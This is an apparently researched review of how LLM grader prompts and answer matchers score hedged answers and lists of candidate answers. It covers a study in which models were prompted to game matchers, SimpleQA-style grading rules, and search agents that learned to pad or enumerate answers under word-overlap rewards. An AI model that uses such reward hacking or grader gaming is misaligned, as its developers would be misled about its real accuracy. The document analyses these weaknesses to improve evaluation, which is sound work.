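Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, took up the question that Chandak and colleagues had left open. They used 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, and divided each set into questions that need calculation and questions that don't. Two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote an ordinary answer of three or four sentences to each question without seeing the options. Each model also wrote three altered answers:

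- The *verbose* answer was 10 to 15 sentences long.
- For the *strategic* answer, the prompt suggested embedding several responses if the model was unsure. It asked for an answer vague enough to game an answer matcher and said that accuracy wasn't necessary.
- For the *forward* answer, the prompt included the options. The model had to put the most correct option near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and to present both as equally valid.

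The forward answer comes closest to an uncommitted list, because it names two rivals and doesn't choose between them.

GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B served as matchers. They scored the answers once as right or wrong (binary scoring) and once on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 (continuous scoring).

All three kinds of altered answer scored lower on average than ordinary answers, except when Gemma-2-2B graded GPQA-Diamond. Khatore and colleagues conclude that answer matching is generally robust to such low-effort manipulation, and that binary scoring is the more robust of the two scoring methods.

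Their most detailed results are for strategic answers on GPQA-Diamond. The attack success rate is the share of all questions on which the strategic answer outscored the ordinary one. Cohen's d is the average score of the strategic answers minus that of the ordinary answers, divided by the pooled standard deviation. Each row of the table below summarises eight results, one for each combination of four matchers and two question types.

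| Model answering | Scoring | Attack success rate | Cohen's d | Positive values of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | binary | 0–9.4% | −0.66 to 0.24 | 2 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | binary | 1.1–7.6% | −0.24 to 0.30 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | continuous | 13.0–34.9% | −0.79 to −0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | continuous | 23.6–48.9% | −0.13 to 0.22 | 7 of 8 |

The strategic answers therefore scored higher than the ordinary ones in 12 of the 32 comparisons. Most of the differences in either direction are small. With about 100 questions per comparison, a standard two-sample test can distinguish d from zero only if its magnitude is above roughly 0.28, and nine of the 32 values meet that threshold. Eight are drops, all for GPT-4.1 mini on questions that need calculation, and the ninth is a rise for Qwen2.5-7B with Gemma-2-2B as the matcher. On GPQA-Diamond, the tactic clearly hurt one model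 on one type of question and made little measurable difference elsewhere.

The drops may have come from models throwing away answers they would have got right, once they no longer had to be accurate, rather than from how the matchers treat lists. Khatore and colleagues give an example about the light that a lithium ion emits. The ordinary answer correctly states that the wavelengths are one ninth of hydrogen's, while the strategic answer states only that they are shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number. The strategic answer is vague but names no rival answers, so a matcher's rejection of it doesn't show how that matcher treats lists. Throwing away correct answers would also explain why GPT-4.1 mini lost the most on calculations, if it could otherwise solve those questions.

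### Why the acceptance rate remains unknown

Khatore and colleagues don't report how many strategic answers named several candidates or how many contained the reference, so their results don't show how often the matcher accepts a list that contains the right answer. Under binary scoring, a strategic answer earns credit if it contains the reference and the matcher accepts it. An average score of 30% could mean that 30% of the answers contained the reference and the matcher accepted them all, or that 60% contained it and the matcher accepted half. Only the second case would show that the matcher rejects some lists that contain the reference.

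The forward answers put a rough upper limit on how often the matcher accepts an answer that contains the reference. The models saw the options when they wrote these answers but not when they wrote the ordinary ones, so the forward answers should contain the reference more often. Chandak and colleagues found that scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by over 20% across models when they removed the options. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without the options and picks the right option 60% of the time with them. If its forward answers score below 40%, the matcher must have accepted fewer than two thirds of those that contained the reference.

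So the matchers probably did reject many two-answer responses, but in this made-up case the acceptance rate could still be 62%. When a model gives its two candidates probabilities of 30% and 20%, listing both scores higher on average than giving only the likelier one if the acceptance rate is above 60%. The forward answers could therefore score lower even with a matcher that rewards lists on hard questions.

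Averages over all questions hide this possibility because they include easy questions on which a model would do better not to list. If a model used the strategic answer on exactly the questions where it turns a failure into a pass, its gain under binary scoring would equal the attack success rate, which reached 9.4 percentage points. No real model could choose that accurately, and some of the reversals may be chance differences between two answers to the same question. Khatore and colleagues could have estimated those differences by collecting a second ordinary answer to each question.

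The attack success rate can also make a lax matcher look robust. A matcher that passes every ordinary answer leaves no failures for the attack to reverse, so its attack success rate is zero. Gemma-2-2B showed signs of this laxness, giving much higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA-Diamond and sometimes marking a whole group of answers correct. Such a grader accepts lists along with nearly everything else, and the choice of matcher may then matter more than the tactic.

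The questions also add some noise. Khatore and colleagues filtered out questions whose wording plainly depended on the options, but their GPQA-Diamond set still contained all 198 questions, including the 72 that Chandak and colleagues had left out of their own comparison. A reasonable answer to one of those 72 may not match the reference, whether or not it is a list.

Khatore and colleagues also used the same prompt for every question, and they leave adaptive attacks to future work. Their results show how two models performed when told to game a matcher in a particular way.

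### Partial credit

Attack success rates are 13% to 49% under continuous scoring and 0% to 9% under binary scoring. These rates are not directly comparable, because an attack on a binary score succeeds only if it changes the grade from wrong to right, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 is enough under continuous scoring.

Average scores are more mixed. For GPT-4.1 mini, the mean of the eight values of d was −0.25 under binary scoring and −0.35 under continuous scoring, so the tactic lowered its scores more when partial credit was available. For Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker model, the mean rose from −0.04 under binary scoring to 0.08 under continuous scoring, so it may have gained a little from partial credit.

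Partial credit can reward a list in the same way as occasional acceptance. A matcher that gives 0.5 to every list containing the reference gives such lists the same average score as one that gives full credit to half of them. A researcher would need the average score of lists that contain the reference to tell whether listing raises scores under continuous scoring, and Khatore and colleagues don't report this either.

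Jeong (2026) writes in *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of open biomedical research questions, that language models grading on a free-form continuous scale tend to give empty or hedging answers partial credit for fluent prose. Jeong doesn't measure how often this happens. Because the benchmark has no answer key, the claim is about graders that work without a reference and is only weak evidence about answer matchers.

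To fix this, Jeong wrote a checklist of five to eight criteria for each question before grading, such as a mechanism that the answer must mention or a false claim that it must avoid. The rank correlation between the scores of different model graders rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Jeong argues that a hedging answer now fails the criteria that require specific facts, which should be true of vague answers. But an answer that names many mechanisms is more likely to include the required one, so these criteria have some of the weakness of a containment check.

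## What do grader instructions say about hedges and lists, and do they work?

Developers give an answer matcher written instructions, called a prompt, along with the question, the reference and the response. The prompt can specify whether "Titan IIIE or Saturn V" earns credit when the reference is "Titan IIIE". Several benchmarks have a rule for such responses, but the rules lead to different verdicts, and the papers that introduce them don't measure how often the grader applies them to lists.

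### SimpleQA's original rule

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA and a grading prompt that later benchmarks have adapted. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, each written to have a single indisputable answer. The grader, a ChatGPT model, marks each response CORRECT, INCORRECT or NOT_ATTEMPTED. The prompt illustrates each grade with possible responses to the same question, which asks for the names of Barack Obama's children.

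Under the prompt's rule, hedging and guessing are fine if the response includes the whole reference answer and nothing incorrect. A response that says most people would answer Malia and Sasha, but that the speaker isn't sure and would have to check, is CORRECT. A response that offers Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia is INCORRECT. So is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan", which adds a wrong name.

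The prompt's reason for marking a response INCORRECT fits the Susan example better than it fits the list. A response is INCORRECT if it contains a factual statement that contradicts the reference, even if that statement is hedged. But "either Titan IIIE or Saturn V" is true if the rocket was a Titan IIIE. A grader that applied only the general rule could mark this response CORRECT, because it contains the whole reference and no false statement. The verdict on lists therefore depends mainly on whether the grader generalises from one example.

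The rule about hedged errors can also apply to a response that settles on the right answer. For example, "It might have been a Saturn V, but I think it was a Titan IIIE" is a committed hedge, but its first half is a hedged wrong answer. The original prompt has no example of this kind.

Wei and colleagues checked the grader informally by reading 100 responses with each of the three grades, and they disagreed with two of the 300 verdicts. A wrongly accepted list could appear only among the 100 responses marked CORRECT. If such lists made up 2% of all CORRECT verdicts, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 13% of the time.

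Another check found errors in the opposite direction. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues examined these 56 and found the grader should have accepted 15. They don't report a similar review of the 944 accepted answers. Accepting a wrong answer is the kind of mistake that would reward a list, and their estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty assumes the grader never made it.

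Some of the faulty questions have more than one right answer. John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. A response that gave both years would be accurate, but under these instructions a grader whose reference lists only one year should reject it.

### The revised rule in SimpleQA Verified

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the SimpleQA benchmark to 1,000 questions and revised the grader prompt. To find where the original prompt left the grader unsure, they collected responses from several models, graded each response ten times at a temperature of 2.0, and read the responses whose grades disagreed most.

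Temperature sets how randomly a model chooses its next word. Compared with the usual setting of 1, a temperature of 2.0 takes the square root of the odds between two grades, so a preference of 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1. A grader with that preference would give at least two different grades in ten tries about 62% of the time, up from 10% at a temperature of 1. The higher setting therefore reveals uncertainty that ordinary grading would seldom show.

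Haas and colleagues describe four patterns that confused the grader:

- Some responses gave the right answer along with extra detail or a correction to the question.
- Some gave a number close to the reference, such as 180 stars an hour when the reference was 200.
- Some claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find.
- Some were soft refusals or hedges. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, one response explained that the series gives no exact number but that he had been there a very long time.

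None of their printed examples of these patterns lists rival answers, and they don't report how many of the disputed responses listed them. Their method would also miss some of the worst cases, because a list that a grader accepts ten times out of ten produces no disagreement and so never reaches the reviewers.

The revised prompt allows a response to mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, and the grader then judges only that one. A response that lists candidates without choosing one counts as NOT_ATTEMPTED. Haas and colleagues moved the example listing Obama's possible children from INCORRECT to NOT_ATTEMPTED, and added a sentence in which the speaker admits to not knowing which pair is right. They explain that listing guesses, one of which may be right, should consistently count as not attempting the question, so that the strategy brings no benefit.

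The new rule grades "It might have been a Saturn V, but I think it was a Titan IIIE" as CORRECT because it commits to the Titan, a case the old rule left open. It also removes an inconsistency in grading numbers. The original prompt grades "around 100k" as NOT_ATTEMPTED when the reference is "120k", because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. A model unsure between 2019 and 2020 could therefore avoid an INCORRECT grade by writing "around 2020", while the more informative "2019 or 2020" would be graded INCORRECT. The revised prompt grades both as NOT_ATTEMPTED.

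The revised prompt may still confuse a grader because it keeps one old reason for NOT_ATTEMPTED, which is that the response leaves out the important information in the reference. That isn't true of a list that contains the reference.

### What the label is worth

Neither label gives a list credit for a right answer, but the choice affects a model's score. Haas and colleagues kept SimpleQA's main metric, the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of attempted questions. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, it works out as

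F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

This has the same form as token F1 but counts questions instead of words. An incorrect answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an unattempted question.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and has to decide what to do about the other 60.

| What the model does on the other 60 | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
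| Lists, graded INCORRECT | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Lists, graded NOT_ATTEMPTED | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.57 |
| Abstains | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.57 |
| Guesses, right 20% of the time | 52 | 48 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Guesses, right 40% of the time | 64 | 36 | 0 | 0.64 |

Guessing on all 60 beats a score of 0.57 only if more than about 29% of the guesses are right. In general, a guess is worth making when its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, because every attempt adds 1 to the denominator and a correct one adds 2 to the numerator. Lipton and colleagues' rule for maximizing F1 has the same factor of one half. Wei and colleagues warn that guessing is always worthwhile under this metric when a model is more than 50% sure. For most models the threshold is well below 50%. GPT-4o's F-score in their tests was 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right.

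A list marked NOT_ATTEMPTED scores the same as "I don't know", so Haas and colleagues are right that listing brings no benefit over abstaining, provided the grader always marks lists that way. If it occasionally marks one CORRECT instead, and never INCORRECT, listing scores better on average than abstaining.

The label also changes how listing compares with guessing. Take the earlier example, in which the likeliest candidate has a probability of 30% and the top three together have 65%, and suppose that the model's F-score is 0.57. On a long test, the effect of one more response on the F-score is proportional to

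2 × (chance of CORRECT) − F × (chance of CORRECT or INCORRECT).

For the single guess, this is 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03. If the grader marks every list it doesn't accept as NOT_ATTEMPTED, the three-item list is worth 0.65a × (2 − 0.57), or 0.93a, where a is again the acceptance rate. This exceeds 0.03 when a is above about 3%. If the grader marks those lists INCORRECT instead, the three-item list is worth 1.30a − 0.57, which exceeds 0.03 only when a is above 46%, the same threshold as under simple right-or-wrong scoring.

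The milder label is therefore fairer to a model that admits it can't choose, but it depends far more on accurate grading. The difference may disappear in training if developers give CORRECT a reward of 1 and both other grades a reward of 0. A rejected list then gets 0 under either label, and the same 46% threshold applies.

Whether a grader marks lists as INCORRECT or as not attempted can make only a small difference to the published scores of models that attempt nearly every question. In Haas and colleagues' results, GPT-5 left 5.4% of questions unattempted and had an F-score of 52.3%. If all of those unattempted responses had been lists and the grader had marked them INCORRECT, the score would have dropped to 50.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro left only 1.1% unattempted. Claude Opus 4 left 64.5%, and the same change would have lowered its score from 28.3% to 19.2%, though many of those responses were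 probably plain refusals.

The number of lists is unknown. Haas and colleagues report the unattempted share under the heading "Hedged", which combines refusals and lists. Any list that the grader wrongly accepted would count towards the accuracy figure instead.

### The same response under other prompts

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, wrote 938 questions about Korean culture and started from the SimpleQA Verified grader prompt. They found that the grader gave NOT_ATTEMPTED too readily. For example, a model was asked who was the first non-Italian to receive the International Puccini Award. It claimed that no clear records existed, and the grader treated this as an honest refusal. Ko, Chae and colleagues added rules to mark invented excuses, irrelevant answers and garbled text INCORRECT.

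One of the new rules conflicts with the older rule about lists. Under the new rule, a response is NOT_ATTEMPTED only if it plainly admits ignorance and offers no guess, and a response that speculates despite its uncertainty is INCORRECT. But the prompt still includes the older rule and its example, which grades a list of Obama's possible children as NOT_ATTEMPTED. The grader therefore has conflicting instructions for the same response, and the F-score depends on which one it follows.

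*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 questions from professional and academic fields. Its grading prompt adds a fourth grade, PARTIAL_ANSWER, for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. One example in the prompt asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. The example response states that the model doesn't know who it was, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The prompt grades this response NOT_ATTEMPTED because it states that the model doesn't know.

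The prompt has no rule for the bare list "Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". It defines CORRECT as fully matching the reference or being equivalent to it, which should exclude a list. But in the main text of their paper, Jackson and colleagues describe a correct answer as one that fully *contains* the reference or is equivalent to it, and a list could meet that definition. The explanation attached to the example could also count against a committed hedge such as "I don't know for certain, but I'd say Carl Ginet", which names the right person but also states that the model doesn't know.

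The table shows how the four prompts' instructions apply to responses to the Uranus question, whose reference answer is "Titan IIIE". "Unclear" means that the instructions support more than one grade, and "no rule" means that no rule or example directly addresses the case.

| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | KoSimpleQA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan IIIE, I think, but I'd have to check | CORRECT | CORRECT | CORRECT | no rule |
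| It might be Saturn V, but I think it was Titan IIIE | unclear | CORRECT | CORRECT | no rule |
| Either Titan IIIE or Saturn V, I'm not sure which | INCORRECT | NOT_ATTEMPTED | unclear | no rule |
| I don't know, but it could be Titan IIIE or Saturn V | INCORRECT | NOT_ATTEMPTED | unclear | NOT_ATTEMPTED |
| Titan IIIE and Saturn V | INCORRECT | INCORRECT | INCORRECT | no rule |
| I don't know | NOT_ATTEMPTED | NOT_ATTEMPTED | NOT_ATTEMPTED | NOT_ATTEMPTED |

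Under SimpleQA Verified, replacing "or" with "and" changes a list's grade from NOT_ATTEMPTED to INCORRECT. That makes sense, because "and" means that both rockets launched the spacecraft. A list with only a comma between its items could be read as either, and Jiang and colleagues' more lenient version of the SimpleQA instructions accepts such a list. Across these prompts, a list that contains the reference answer can thus receive any of the three grades.

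AA-Omniscience's scoring makes the NOT_ATTEMPTED verdict especially valuable. Its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and other responses count as zero. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested at launch scored above zero. They point out that a model that refused every question would have come fourth, although none came close to refusing them all.

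A model that answered every question with "I don't know, but it could be X or Y" would also score zero if the grader always followed the fake-barns example. If the grader mistakenly marked 5% of these responses CORRECT, the model would score 5.0, higher than the 4.8 of Claude 4.1 Opus, which led the ranking.

Developers can also drop NOT_ATTEMPTED and use only two grades. A list that isn't graded correct is then graded incorrect, but abstaining earns no more than a wrong guess. Alternatively, developers can have the grader copy out one final answer before comparing it with the reference. The instructions then have to cover responses that contain two answers. If the grader copies both, it still has to decide how to grade a list, and if it picks one, its choice can determine the grade.

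### Tests of whether wording changes the verdicts

The clearest evidence that the wording of the grader's prompt matters comes from Ko and colleagues. They measured how often the grader agreed with human experts on whether responses from one Korean model, HCX SEED 14B in reasoning mode, were NOT_ATTEMPTED or INCORRECT. Agreement was 75.27% with the earlier prompt and 97.58% with theirs. If the experts' labels stayed the same, the new wording changed at least 22% of the verdicts.

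This shows that a grader can follow detailed instructions about borderline responses. But the test covered excuses, irrelevant answers and gibberish, and Ko and colleagues don't report results for lists. It also left out the distinction that matters most for lists, between CORRECT and the other two grades, so a grader could separate refusals from errors almost perfectly and still accept lists.

Haas and colleagues compare grades before and after their grading changes, but only for numeric answers. They replaced SimpleQA's general rule about significant figures with an acceptable range for each numeric reference. For a question whose reference is 8,282 United Nations volunteers, the response "8,333" went from INCORRECT to CORRECT. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. They don't report the effect of the rule about lists. Their comparison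 of model scores on the old and new benchmarks doesn't measure that effect either, because they used the same grader for both.

Jackson and colleagues chose their grader, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, because its grades matched human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5. They don't report how much better they matched or which responses caused the disagreements. They also ran the benchmark ten times for a sample of models and found almost no variation in the index, but a grader that wrongly accepted the same lists every time would also produce a stable index.

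No one has published a comparison, for these benchmarks, of the same lists graded under two prompts. Moving the list example from INCORRECT to NOT_ATTEMPTED may have changed how graders treat lists, or graders may already have rejected most of them. Khatore and colleagues tested answer matchers but didn't compare grading prompts, so their results don't settle this.

Human raters can also misapply a written rule. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had two raters label the factual answers of five open-weight models as correct, incorrect or abstained. The rules counted a reply that only asked for clarification as an abstention. The raters agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual answers that both labelled, but a later audit found that they had marked many clarification requests as incorrect instead of abstained. Both raters had given the same wrong label to all 19 such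 replies among the shared answers.

Sadi and colleagues relabeled 247 of 1,420 factual responses as abstained. Both raters had made the same mistake, so their agreement hid it. Similarly, high agreement between a grader and human experts is evidence that the grader handles lists correctly only if the experts applied the rule for lists correctly.

### Does rejecting lists punish honest doubt?

A natural objection to strict graders is that they discourage models from admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument against most existing benchmarks. It argues that developers put language models in the position of students taking an exam, who may get a mark for bluffing but get nothing for leaving a question blank, and that confident false answers persist partly for this reason.

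Kalai and colleagues argue formally that abstaining can never have the highest expected score if a grader gives every response either 1 or 0 and always gives abstentions 0. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, some response has a chance of earning 1. They also looked at ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contains false claims.

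Kalai and colleagues compare two models that have the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure, while model B always guesses, so B scores higher. They don't consider a third model that lists its candidate answers whenever it is unsure, which would beat both if the grader accepts lists. Their conclusion that a confident best guess is optimal therefore assumes a grader that rejects lists. With a laxer grader, the same incentive to avoid abstaining leads models to list several answers instead of bluffing with one.

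A grader can reject lists of answers and still accept an answer that expresses doubt. Under the SimpleQA prompts, "Titan IIIE, but I'm not certain" earns full credit if the answer is right and is graded INCORRECT if it is wrong, just like the plain answer "Titan IIIE". The hedge tells the reader that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't change the score. A model that hedges only when it is likely to be wrong therefore scores the same as one that never hedges.

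The objection has more force when two candidates are equally likely. "It was one of these two, and I can't tell which" then describes the model's uncertainty most accurately, and it is more useful than "I don't know" because it leaves the reader only two rockets to check. SimpleQA Verified gives it the same grade as "I don't know", and the original SimpleQA prompt gives it a worse one, so under the original prompt the model would score better by answering "I don't know". A committed hedge, such as "Titan IIIE, though Saturn V is just as likely", avoids most of this loss because it gives the reader the same information while still offering one answer to be graded.

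A grader would have little reason to treat hedging words as evidence of error, because the reference already shows which answers are wrong. Hedging words are also poor evidence of error. Sadi and colleagues had models answer 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. The incomplete version of one question, "Of which tribe was this chief?", left out Geronimo's name. Nobody asked the models to state their confidence. The raters noted whether each answer contained a phrase such as "I think" or "might".

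| | Contained a hedge | No hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Right answers | 11.1% | 88.9% |

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. A hedge was therefore some sign of error, but a grader that rejected every hedged answer would have rejected one in nine right answers. The wording separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half.

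Wrong answers included a hedge 27.3% of the time when the key detail was removed and 22.3% of the time when it was present, a difference that could be due to chance. When the detail was missing, the models either asked for it or mostly answered as though the question were complete.

The system prompt behind these figures asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The raters agreed only moderately about what counted as a hedge until they reread the definitions and scored hedging again. Sadi and colleagues also didn't separate replies that hedged but committed to one answer from replies that listed several, and raters judged both kinds on their content. The results support ignoring expressions of doubt when grading, but they don't show how often models list rival answers without being asked to.

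To reward honest doubt directly, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) AA-Omniscience uses the penalty for t = 0.5, though it tells models only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the target openly. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are each best under a different penalty, and neither can know which one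 applies.

A grader with a confidence target still needs a rule about lists, and the target can increase the incentive to list. At t = 0.5, the model in the running example should abstain rather than give its best single answer. But if the grader accepted every list that contained the right answer, the three-item list would have a 65% chance of being accepted, which clears the target, and would score 0.30 on average. Kalai and colleagues describe the ideal behaviour as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident, and a list could meet that description. If the grader instead treats lists as "I don't know", as SimpleQA Verified does, the list scores 0, the same as abstaining.

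## Do search agents trained on word-overlap rewards learn to list answers?

Khatore and colleagues told their models to game the grader. Most of the evidence that models learn to do this in training, without being told to, comes from search agents rewarded for sharing words with the reference answer. Several teams report that such agents began writing longer answers, and some describe answers that covered several possibilities at once. The teams measured answer length and accuracy, but none of those that describe this behaviour reports how many answers were lists. The evidence for listing is therefore limited to what researchers noticed when they read the answers and whether the reward would have favoured lists.

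### Token recall and a length penalty

In *MASKSEARCH*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained search agents in two stages. The agents first learned to use search to fill in words removed from Wikipedia passages, and then to answer questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two linked facts. For reinforcement learning, they used DAPO, a relative of GRPO, with half the reward for following the required format and half for the answer. They tried three versions of the answer reward: token recall, token recall minus a penalty for length, and a score of 0 or 1 from a large language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

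Wu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a development set as it trained under each version of the reward. With token recall, which doesn't penalize extra words, the model's responses became much longer, and they describe the additions as irrelevant information. When the 72B model graded the answers, the version trained on recall did markedly worse than the other two.

The length penalty was meant to supply that reason. Write *L* for the length of the answer divided by the length of the reference. The answer reward is then

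recall − α × min(max(log₂(*L*/β), 0), γ), with α = 0.2, β = 8 and γ = 4.

Answers up to eight times as long as the reference have no deduction, because the logarithm is zero or negative. Each doubling in length beyond that adds 0.2 to the deduction, up to a maximum of 0.8.

| Answer length relative to the reference | Deduction | Reward if it contains the reference | Reward if it shares no words with it |
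|---|---|---|---|
| up to 8 times | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 16 times | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 32 times | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 64 times | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 128 times or more | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

This penalizes long padding heavily but short lists not at all. If the candidates are all as long as the reference, the model can name eight without a penalty, and for those eight the rule works exactly like a containment check. A ninth would lower the reward by only 0.034, so it would be worth adding if it had more than a 3.4% chance of being right.

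The penalty is also lenient on long passages of retrieved text. A 98-word passage that includes "Titan IIIE" is 49 times as long as the reference, but it still scores 0.48, compared with 0.04 under token F1.

Wu and colleagues report that the penalty shortened answers substantially, but they observed that the model could still exploit the reward by enumerating within the limit. The observation is credible because the formula rewards this behaviour. But they describe it in a single clause and don't report how often it happened. "Enumeration" could mean rival answers to the question, or a string of names from the pages the agent had read.

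A stricter setting of the same formula wouldn't have solved the problem. With β = 1, the deduction would begin as soon as an answer was longer than the reference, but because it is logarithmic, it would grow by less with each additional item. In the running example, with candidates at 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%, listing one or two candidates would score 0.30 on average, three would score 0.33, and four would score 0.35. The stricter setting would also reduce the credit for correct answers written in full sentences.

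Using the 72B model's verdict as the reward worked much better. Wu and colleagues report that it beat plain recall by 34.71 and recall with the penalty by 19.48. These appear to be percentage points on the 72B model's own grading. If so, adding the penalty to recall closed about 15 points of the 35-point gap. The same model seems to have supplied both the reward and the test grades, so part of the advantage could come from the agent learning what that grader accepts.

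Wan and colleagues' results make that explanation less likely for their own agent but can't settle the question for MaskSearch. Their agent did much better after they switched its reward from token F1 to verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, even though the stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the tests. They saw no clear difference in performance when the training verdicts came instead from GPT-5-Nano, another company's model. They do not attribute the gain over token F1 to fewer lists.

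Wu and colleagues adopted the judge's verdict as the training reward but still scored agents by token recall in their main comparison on six benchmarks. That comparison can't show whether agents still listed answers, because any list containing the reference answer would get full marks.

### An "exact match" reward that led to long answers

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report something similar in *ZEROSEARCH*, where they train search agents without a search engine. A second language model writes the documents that a search might have returned, some useful and some misleading. In preliminary experiments with exact match as the reward, the policy produced "excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the correct answer", so they switched to token F1.

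Strict exact match can't reward such answers, and Sun and colleagues use the term in its strict sense when they describe their tests. They don't state which rule the preliminary runs used, but it was probably a containment check, which some papers call "cover exact match". Their remedy, changing to F1, also suggests this. They wanted to reduce the reward for long answers, and replacing a containment check with F1 would do that. Replacing strict equality with F1 would increase the reward, because an answer that contains the reference among other words would go from 0 to partial credit.

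The rule may instead have been strict, and the answers may have grown for some other reason. Their length could be observed directly, but the purpose ZeroSearch gives for it is an interpretation, which makes sense only if the reward gave credit for including the reference answer in a longer one. ZeroSearch reports no lengths or scores from these runs. It is therefore a second report of answers that grew to cover more possibilities, but it isn't evidence that strict exact match causes listing.

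F1 still gives an agent some incentive to list two answers when the second is nearly as likely to be correct as the first. The published ZeroSearch results don't show whether the final agents did this. Sun and colleagues trained on F1 but tested with strict exact match, which marks a list wrong even if it contains the reference answer. The best 7B agent averaged 40.93% across seven benchmarks, and any lists it wrote would be among the remaining 59%, along with ordinary mistakes. Two sample runs in the appendix each end in one short answer, such as "Katharine Ross", but they were chosen to illustrate successful searches.

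### F1 compared with exact match

Many developers of search agents have made the same switch to F1. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) called the switch close to standard and tested whether it helps. They rebuilt Search-R1, a widely used method that trains a model with an exact-match reward to alternate between reasoning and search. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and changed only the reward.

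Answers were longer with F1 than with exact match. Over the first 250 training steps, before anything went wrong, the mean length was 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match. The 90th-percentile length was 4 with F1 and 3 with exact match. Xu and colleagues don't give the unit, which is probably words or tokens.

That difference is much smaller than the padding in MaskSearch, and it may not come from lists. If it came entirely from two-item lists joined by "or", with names of the usual length, about one answer in eight would be a list of nearly six words. But 90% of the answers had four words or fewer, so such lists can't explain the whole difference. Lists of very short names could still explain it, and so could more detailed single answers. If the reference is "Luther Gulick", "Luther Halsey Gulick" earns 0.80 under F1 and nothing under exact match, so F1 discourages extra detail less.

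Training on F1 also gave worse results, even when F1 was the evaluation metric. The table shows averages over seven benchmarks. "F1+" is a modified reward that subtracts 0.1 if the agent never searches and another 0.1 if it never answers. The last column shows the average partial credit from answers that aren't exact matches.

| Model | Training reward | Exact match | F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
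| 7B | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.080 |
| 7B | Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.074 |
| 7B | F1+ | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.096 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 | 0.062 |
| 3B | Exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 | 0.055 |
| 3B | F1+ | 0.321 | 0.400 | 0.079 |

The gap between F1 and exact match is clearer for the larger model. For the 3B model, it is under 0.01 on either measure. The tables give one score per setting and don't show how much scores vary across repeated runs. Plain F1 also won on some individual benchmarks.

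In Xu and colleagues' analysis, when the F1-trained agent's score dropped sharply, so did the share of questions it answered, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the score fell because the agent drifted towards giving no answer, not towards listing answers, although Xu and colleagues suggest that the bias towards longer answers hurt performance.

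The success of F1+ supports this reading. F1+ adds two penalties, for skipping a search and for skipping an answer, but rewards lists exactly as F1 does, so it shouldn't have fixed the problem if lists were the main cause. Yet it produced the highest average under strict exact match, which gives every list of rival answers a score of 0. An agent that listed answers on a large share of the questions it could otherwise answer would be unlikely to come first on that measure.

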